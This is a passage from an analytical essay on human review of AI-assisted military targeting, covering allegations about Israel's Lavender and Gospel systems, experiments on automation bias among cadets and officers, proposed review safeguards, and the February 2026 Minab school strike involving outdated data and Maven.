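A 30-minute minimum for deliberation would prevent a force from attacking a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, and people in a nearby town may be harmed as a result. A force therefore needs a shorter minimum for dynamic targets, or a commander who can waive it. Staff may then call targets urgent to avoid the wait. One safeguard is to require the commander to record what the force would lose by waiting, and to check a sample of the waivers later to see whether the targets had been about to move.

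Missile-defence crews have too little time to deliberate during an attack. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) discusses missile and drone defence as work in which seconds matter. A crew that has to pause for a minute cannot intercept a rocket that lands 40 seconds after launch. Commanders can deliberate only beforehand, about which objects the system may engage, which air corridors it must leave alone and when operators should switch to manual control. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in 2003, which is a strong reason to take time over those decisions.

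### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in some years, and that the AI-based system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. By the military's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is almost 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the May 2021 fighting.

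One source who had worked in the unit that produces the targets told the magazine that staff had "no time to delve deep into the target" and felt judged by how many targets they generated. Another former officer said that a person would look at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it.

The journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army relied on it almost completely. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications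 were wrong.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it even by the system's own criteria. By checking the person's sex, however carefully, an officer would have caught the mistake only when the software had marked a woman.

In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, an officer says they did "dozens" of these 20-second reviews a day and had "zero added-value as a human". Three dozen reviews take 12 minutes at that speed and would take six hours at ten minutes each, which fits into a working day. The officer may have had other duties, and "dozens" is imprecise, but a lack of time does not seem to fully explain the haste. According to Fortune (2024), the sources said they spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most people on it mattered so little.

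The length of the list was an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it sounds. At half an hour per person, reviewing 37,000 people would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for a hundred reviewers working eight hours a day. The army would have started some attacks weeks later and would probably have missed some fighters. If the officers are right, it chose instead to accept a known rate of error.

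The sources also described approvals that covered whole categories of target. One said that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed staff to act on every file with a prediction of five or fewer civilian deaths. If so, the directive set the acceptable number of deaths before anyone opened a file, and a longer review of each file would not have changed that limit.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. It denied making those assessments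 by category. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported an earlier IDF claim that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

These denials do not rebut all of the allegations. An officer could follow a directive to examine each target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it, and the reply includes no figure for how long reviews took. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about what Lavender is and how much its output was checked.

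The evidence for the officers' account also has limits. Fortune could not verify it, and all the sources were anonymous. The 20-second figure seems to come from one officer describing their own practice, although later retellings attribute it to several. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

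Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. In December 2024 the *New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, at least 25 of whom had helped to select or vet targets, according to Country News. According to Ynetnews's summary, the investigation found that the military exhausted its pre-war target list within days and then adopted an unproven method that relied heavily on AI. The *Times* described Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description than to *+972*'s. But six officers said that such databases sometimes held outdated information, which made misidentification more likely. A reviewer would probably need more than 20 seconds to discover that a phone had changed hands.

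The military acknowledged to the *New York Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its methods remained lawful. A *Washington Post* investigation from the same month found that senior officers had argued fiercely about the quality of AI-generated intelligence since well before the war.

Together, the reports make it likely that at least some staff approved some targets far too quickly to judge them. They don't establish how common this was or how many people died because of it.

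### Whether a minimum time becomes empty waiting

A minimum review time doesn't ensure that an officer thinks about the case. An officer whose only task is to confirm that the target is male would finish in 20 seconds and spend the rest of a half-hour minimum waiting. This would delay the force without benefiting civilians. The wait might even do harm if commanders or courts took it as proof that somebody had considered the case.

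Older mistakes also show that people can get a target wrong even when they have time. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade raised his concern three days before the strike, but it never reached anyone who could stop it.

More time with the same information may not help much either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Since all the reports agreed, another ten minutes with them might only have made him more certain. Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes leaving the decision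 to it. Unlike a fixed timer, such a tool could show a commander when a pause is worth taking.

Time is necessary for a proper review even though it isn't sufficient, which is the best reply to the objection that extra time would be empty waiting. Nobody can look at the original video, find out who uses a phone now and search for a school at the address in 20 seconds. If reviewers have less time than these checks take, their reviews will fail whatever else a force does to improve them. Experiments are needed to measure how much extra minutes beyond that minimum reduce people's reliance on a wrong output.

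So reviewers should have set tasks to do during the minimum time. For the warehouse, the reviewer might have to open the original images, write down the most plausible innocent explanation for the lorries and say what evidence rules it out. If nothing does, the reviewer sends the file back. Reviewers will eventually start to paste in stock phrases, so a supervisor needs to read some of the answers. The supervisor can also check how often reviewers reject nominations. If earlier checks suggest that one nomination in ten is wrong and the reviewers reject one in 500, they are probably letting the time run out without doing the work.

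Officers must also be willing to act on what they find. Sources for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* said that Israeli officials had lowered the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would permit. The experts it interviewed put the responsibility on these human decisions more than on the software. A reviewer with half an hour for each file might have noticed that a man's children were asleep in the house, but the rules the sources described could still have allowed the strike.

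Reviewers also need someone to take their doubts to. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) reports that an emphasis on technology had eroded the "culture of warning" in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit where even junior analysts could once easily brief top commanders. A few years earlier, the unit's commander, in a book published under a pen name, had called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An organisation that sees its reviewers this way is unlikely to use a mandatory half hour well, because it will regard the time as a fault to remove in the next version of the software.

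## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps them

Extra time and a second source help little if reviewers accept whatever the software proposes. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a sound output because they distrust the software. Researchers have recently begun testing soldiers for both mistakes and have found less deference to machines than many critics of military AI expect.

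### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Cadets did five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with ten or seven seconds for each identification. They answered first, then in most rounds received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of them 25 or younger and with some university education.

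The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to answer the question. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that when the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed it. These estimates leave out people whose first answer was already wrong and who then saw the AI agree with it.

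Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison of wrong switches doesn't have this problem, because nobody switches to an answer they have already given.

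The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education made the difference, but they acknowledge that their design can't prove it.

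### Why deference varies so much between experiments

An earlier experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference. In each series, the 135 participants saw eight grey images, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile.

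When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. People were more likely to change their answer if they considered the robot intelligent or had been less sure of their first answer. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

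At the other extreme, a study of 81 trainee officers in Australia found that AI advice made no significant difference to whether they made the right decision about shooting. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had the trainees operate a simulated remote weapon while watching clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

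A likely reason these results differ is that some participants could check the advice and others couldn't. The Australian trainees could see the rifle or camera, and in the easier rounds the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants couldn't look again because the symbol had gone. The samples and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, and *Stop Saying "AI"* cautions that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. Target files also vary in how easily an officer can check them. An officer can look again at a vehicle in drone video, but can't check a threat score based on someone's phone records unless the file includes the records and someone has time to read them.

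There is less evidence on time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original aircraft test with 9,000 adults, from whom the later study drew its 702. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds hid one of the aircraft's features as well as giving people less time, so the increase can't be attributed to time alone. The test also compared seven seconds with ten, which is weak evidence about the difference between five minutes and thirty.

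### Distrust of sound outputs

The largest experiment with military personnel found aversion to AI rather than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), as summarised in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a close replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their aversion was strong, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

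Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human officers than from an AI decision-support system, but this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky objects that lawyers and ethicists often assume such bias without testing for it, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

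The study's main limit as evidence on error detection is that it measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to recognise a bad one. Someone can be wary of AI in general and still fail to notice that a particular record is out of date. The finding that explanations closed the gap is not necessarily good news either. If explanations made participants readier to approve sound and unsound recommendations alike, they would increase the number of wrong strikes.

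Senior US officers also describe themselves as cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a fictional AI-enabled technology used in a major war, which differed in features such as precision, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell most, by 0.31, when the technology caused the highest number of civilian deaths.

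Lushenko takes these results as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between uses of AI. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who expresses little trust in AI may still approve its nominations at the end of a long shift.

People under stress can make deadly mistakes by distrusting a machine as well as by deferring to one. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had labelled the airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some of them reported it descending towards the ship while the ship's own data showed it climbing. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output. Training them to be more suspicious of computers would not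 have helped. The Patriot crews who fired on coalition aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake of trusting their system's wrong label. A remedy therefore has to get people to look at the evidence, whether the wrong label comes from software or from a colleague.

### How far the experiments apply to combat

In the West Point test the advice was wrong about half the time. A deployed targeting system would probably be wrong much less often, and that could make its users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The 8 per cent figure for cadets may therefore be too low for an officer who has just seen 50 good nominations in a row.

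The cadets also took a survey that lasted about 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. They had no queue of files to review, no superior asking for more targets and no comrades who had been killed. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The Israeli experiment had a realistic interface, but University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes it as a survey with simulated scenarios. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make participants feel the gravity of the decision by reminding them that mistakes could kill children, but say that they didn't intend to model real targeting procedures.

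The surveys also test individuals for bias, so they would not detect an armed force's policy of ordering staff to defer to an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if its standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think the early reports that operators of Lavender had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

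Another gap is that the West Point design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because software gave no warning. In targeting, for example, the software might not flag a clinic, so the reviewer would see no warning and have no advice to reject.

The experiments are more useful for identifying what makes people likely to defer to AI than for predicting how often officers accept wrong outputs in a war, a rate that only the officers' own force can measure.

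### What the remedies add to review time

None of these experiments measured how much work the proposed remedies would add for a targeting staff. The table gives rough estimates, based on assumptions, for a force that reviews 1,000 nominations a day at half an hour each, or 500 hours of work a day.

| Remedy | Assumption | Added work per day |
|---|---|---|
| Showing data age, sources and uncertainty | 1 more minute of reading per file | 17 hours |
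| Recording one's own judgement first | 3 minutes per file | 50 hours |
| Written reason | 4 minutes per file | 67 hours |
| Training on known failures | 1 working day in 20 | None during review, but about 5% more staff |
| Planted errors | 20 extra files | 10 hours |
| Second reviewer | 30 minutes each for the 200 riskiest files | 100 hours |

Adopting all these measures would add about 243 hours, an increase of almost half, and the force would need roughly 39 reviewers on duty instead of 26. That is a large increase, but still far fewer people than targeting cells used before AI. When a moving launcher must be reviewed in five minutes, there is no time for the extra eight minutes per file. The reviewer could still read a well-designed screen and state a first judgement aloud, and a supervisor could ask for the written reason afterwards.

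### Showing where an output comes from

The second of the ICRC's sixteen recommendations concerns interface design. For the warehouse, the first screen might show that the latest video is nine hours old, that the building record dates from 2015, and that nobody has tested the classifier in towns at night. The original images and the full list of sources would be one click away. A reviewer will probably miss the date of the building record if it comes after 40 other fields.

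The Israeli experiments support giving reviewers more information, but more explanation isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs prompt users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A fluent paragraph explaining why the warehouse is a rocket store may therefore do more harm than a link to the four videos.

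Statements about reliability also have to be true, because people act on them. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right. A supplier's "extensively tested" label could have the same effect on officers in a war. An interface should instead give the test result for conditions like those in the file, or state that there is none.

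### Answering before seeing the output

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first should stop the software's answer from shaping how they look at the evidence. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all did this, yet Holbrook's participants still abandoned their own answers in most cases of disagreement. Answering first is therefore not enough when people have no way to check who is right. None of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell from them how much answering first helps.

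The recorded answer is useful mainly because it lets the force restrict when reviewers change their minds. If Holbrook's participants had been unable to change their answers without new evidence, they would have kept their accuracy of about 72 per cent. A targeting staff could similarly bar reviewers from switching to the software's answer unless they cite something they had overlooked in the file or send the case to a colleague. The force could also use the records to measure how often its reviewers give up right answers for wrong ones.

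A reviewer who opens a file already knows that the software nominated the building, so the form should ask an open question, such as "What is this building used for?", before it shows the software's classification. A force could also mix in files on ordinary buildings that the software did not nominate, so that a building's presence in the queue is no longer a hint, although each of these files takes as long to review as a real one.

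### Written reasons

Requiring a written reason forces a reviewer to connect the decision to something in the file. The rule should apply to approvals as well as rejections. If only a rejection requires four minutes of typing, a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve.

But people don't always know what influenced them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and one called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Nobody mentioned following the robot blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These reasons may be sincere, but someone the robot had persuaded could have given the same ones.

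A supervisor should therefore look for checkable facts in what a reviewer writes. A colleague can check "Lorries unloaded tubes about four metres long on the second night" against the video and disagree, whereas "Consistent with enemy activity" could appear in any file. The evidence that writing improves detection is limited, so a force that adopts the practice should test it and drop it if reviewers catch no more errors than they do without it.

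### Training on known failures

The ICRC's twelfth recommendation is about training. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't show how much is due to training and how much to skill, selection or prior interest in AI.

A short course, such as a one-hour briefing on what the software can do, could make matters worse. In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched to its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They attribute this to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it before they know its weaknesses. The study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

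General warnings may also lead people to ignore correct labels, as the Australian trainees, who knew that labels could be wrong, apparently did. Training on specific failures should work better, because people learn when to be suspicious. Reviewers might work through 30 old files, including a school that the database listed as a barracks and a decoy that the classifier labelled as real. The files should also include correct nominations that looked doubtful, because a crew that learns only about false alarms may dismiss a true one. The training will also need updating when the software changes, or reviewers will keep looking for faults that developers have already corrected.

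### Planted errors

A force can measure how well its reviewers detect mistakes by adding files it knows to be wrong to their queue. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. For targeting, staff could take an old nomination of a building that turned out to be a shelter, change the location and place it in the queue. A hidden marker must prevent the file from reaching the people who plan strikes. Immediately after deciding, the reviewer should learn that the file was a test.

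Small samples give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60 to 79 per cent. A team given 20 planted files a day would reach 100 in five days, but an individual reviewer would take months. The results are therefore better suited to judging the process than to ranking officers.

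Planted errors also allow an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the planted errors and reject 35 real nominations that prove to be wrong, there were probably about 50 wrong nominations, of which about 15 got through. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A force that plants much easier ones will greatly overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch.

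Planting errors may improve detection as well as measure it. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become less alert when automation is almost always right, so seeing a planted error every day or two could keep them checking. Nobody appears to have tested this in a targeting staff. It is probably the best value of all the remedies, because it takes few resources and shows whether the others are working.

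### A second reviewer who can stop a strike

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9 per cent of errors get past both. But a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may go along with it. If that happens half the time, almost 20 per cent get through. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent of trials) as on advice from an AI (6.5 per cent), so there is little reason to expect reviewers to defer less to a colleague than to software. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence without the first one's verdict.

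The second reviewer also needs authority to put the target on hold. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade had relevant knowledge but could only make telephone calls. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the general point that a human in the loop may not be able to intervene. That person may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may be too slow.

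Giving either reviewer a veto means that more valid targets are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, the two together reject almost 10 per cent. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason to reserve the second review for files on people or on buildings near housing, and for cases in which the first reviewer disagreed with the software. If the two reviewers work at the same time, the second review requires more staff but hardly delays the strike.

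### If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer

Supporters of faster targeting can object that people make more mistakes than good software does, so letting them overrule it will make the results worse. This can happen. What matters is the error rate of the software and the reviewer together, which depends on how often the software is wrong (e), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (d) and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects (r):

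error rate of the pair = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × r

The next table applies this to 1,000 nominations and a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid targets.

| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets in the list | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved after review | 50 | 10 |
| Valid targets wrongly rejected | 45 | 49 |
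| Total errors after review | 95 | 59 |

With the better software, review almost triples the number of errors, from 20 to 59. On a simple count, this reviewer reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 9 per cent of the time. Lushenko cites research in other fields in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. In Holbrook's experiment, people did better than the robot on their own, and listening to it made them worse.

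But wrongly approving a target is more serious than wrongly rejecting a fixed one, which usually only delays the attack. Even with the better software, review cuts the number of wrong targets approved from 20 to 10, which is easily worth 49 delays. The balance is less clear for launchers, and in missile defence a wrong rejection may kill people.

A force can also improve the combined performance of software and reviewer by giving reviewers work that the software does badly. If a classifier recognises vehicles better than people do, asking an officer to check its answer against the same blurred image will mostly add mistakes. The officer is more useful checking whether the building record is out of date, or asking someone who knows the town. If this raised the share of errors caught to 80 per cent and lowered wrongful rejections to 2 per cent, the better software and its reviewer would approve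 4 wrong targets in 1,000 and reject about 20 valid ones.

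## The Minab school strike of February 2026

US forces bombed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, apparently because a record of the building was out of date. That day, the first of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US forces used Maven to help them strike about 1,000 targets. Unlike a mobile rocket launcher, the school was in a fixed location, and Washington had helped to choose the date of the attack, so the constraints should have been easier to apply than in most wartime strikes.

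### The strike and who carried it out

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. After the war began that morning, staff asked parents by phone to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less. The first missile hit at about 11.20 and a second followed soon after. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the events from the accounts of survivors, relatives and local media. It quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said the second missile hit the prayer room, where teachers had taken a group of pupils for protection.

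*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran puts the toll at 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars gives the same two figures and names each victim, so the two counts may not be independent. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Reports from March give tolls of 165 to about 175. The early figures are less reliable because forensic staff needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims.

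President Trump at first blamed Iran. But Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, located a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the military base beside the school, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Zachary Cohen of CNN reports that the US military's initial damage assessments pointed to the United States within a week. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the strike "correlated" with a US attack on the base. By late September, the US government had not formally accepted responsibility.

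The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) explains in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and had been reckless in failing to verify what it was, which is not a finding that they knew it was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission worked without US evidence because Washington did not answer any of its three letters.

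In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had reached the narrower conclusion that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. This is easier to establish because a state can breach its duty to take precautions without any individual committing a war crime.

### How a school stayed in the target database

The school building was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Journalists have traced how it became a target using satellite images, web pages and people who know about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Airwars has collected findings by NPR, Reuters and the *New York Times*. The Decoder summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises one by Bloomberg, and *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*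 (Reed, 2026) summarises one by CNN. The table shows the evidence for each step.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall goes up between the school and the base | Satellite images that NPR reviewed |
| By 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from above | Commercial satellite images |
| For years before the strike | Photographs of the pupils and their activities are online | Web pages that Reuters found |
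| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the official target database | Press accounts of the unpublished investigation |
| Dates not public | Staff review the building several times, but nobody updates the database | The *Los Angeles Times* account |
| Shortly before the strike | Senior officers receive messages that the intelligence on targets in Iran is years old | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
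| Before the strike | Central Command sets the coordinates from outdated data | People briefed on the preliminary investigation |
| 28 February 2026 | At least two missiles hit the school | Video, witnesses and a list of named victims |

The physical history of the site is well documented and anyone can check it, but almost everything reported about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials. Several news organisations report that the data was outdated, which makes the claim more credible, but their sources may all have been describing the same internal findings.

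The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground markings had become visible a year earlier, so the imagery's age alone may not explain the mistake. It should have shown a school to anyone looking for one, unless it was much less sharp than the commercial pictures. An analyst did notice the change in 2019.

The repeated reviews are harder to explain because no public account describes what the reviewers checked. If they only confirmed that a building still stood at the coordinates, the school would have passed every time. If they compared the file with the database entry it came from, they were checking the entry against itself, much as reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

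The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees it and is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and in 2020 congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The problem also affected Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When reporters asked the agency about these faults, a spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of its analysts.

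Target vetting might have caught the error, but US doctrine makes it optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, though this does not confirm that it took place. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

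The most serious allegation against the commanders comes from CNN's sources, who said that senior officers knew the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, 2026) and went ahead regardless. The warnings reportedly concerned the target data in general, and nothing made public suggests that anyone told the commanders about this school. If the account is right, they knew that some of their records were probably wrong, without knowing that the school's record was one of them.

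### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics blamed AI within days. On 18 March, the news site Semafor published the opposite view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who compile target lists long before a war. They said the base in Minab had probably been on such a list for years and that AI served mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

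These sources seem right about the origin of the mistake, since the wrong classification is older than Maven's use in targeting. But much of what they told Semafor described normal procedure. They said, for instance, that human reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and that any anomaly would usually have led to a closer comparison of images by computer vision. They did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab.

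Bloomberg's investigation in September reported a larger role for AI. According to Erfan, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike to old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. They used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file.

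Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may fairly describe what the company had agreed to supply. If so, some of Maven's users misunderstood what the software did, which is a serious problem even if it worked as designed.

The Pentagon has published no findings, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg named AI as one of several causes. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, which goes further than the article.

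Reports also conflict on how the school got onto the first day's target list. Klare says Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Semafor's sources describe a list that people compiled over decades. All three accounts could be true, because "recommended" may mean only that Maven added an existing record to that day's plan. In that case, people made the original error and the software passed it on to a commander.

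David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon officials also say that commanders decide on every strike. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because Bloomberg's sources do not allege that Maven launched the missiles, and an officer who approved the target after a few seconds would also have made the final decision.

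On the available evidence, AI did not create the error. The same record could have led to the same strike in a campaign without AI, particularly since the base next door belonged to a force among the main US targets. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven contributed because it let staff prepare so many targets so quickly, and because some staff wrongly believed it was carrying out a check. It is uncertain whether staff working more slowly would have found the school, since earlier reviews had missed it.

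### Whether the constraints were in place

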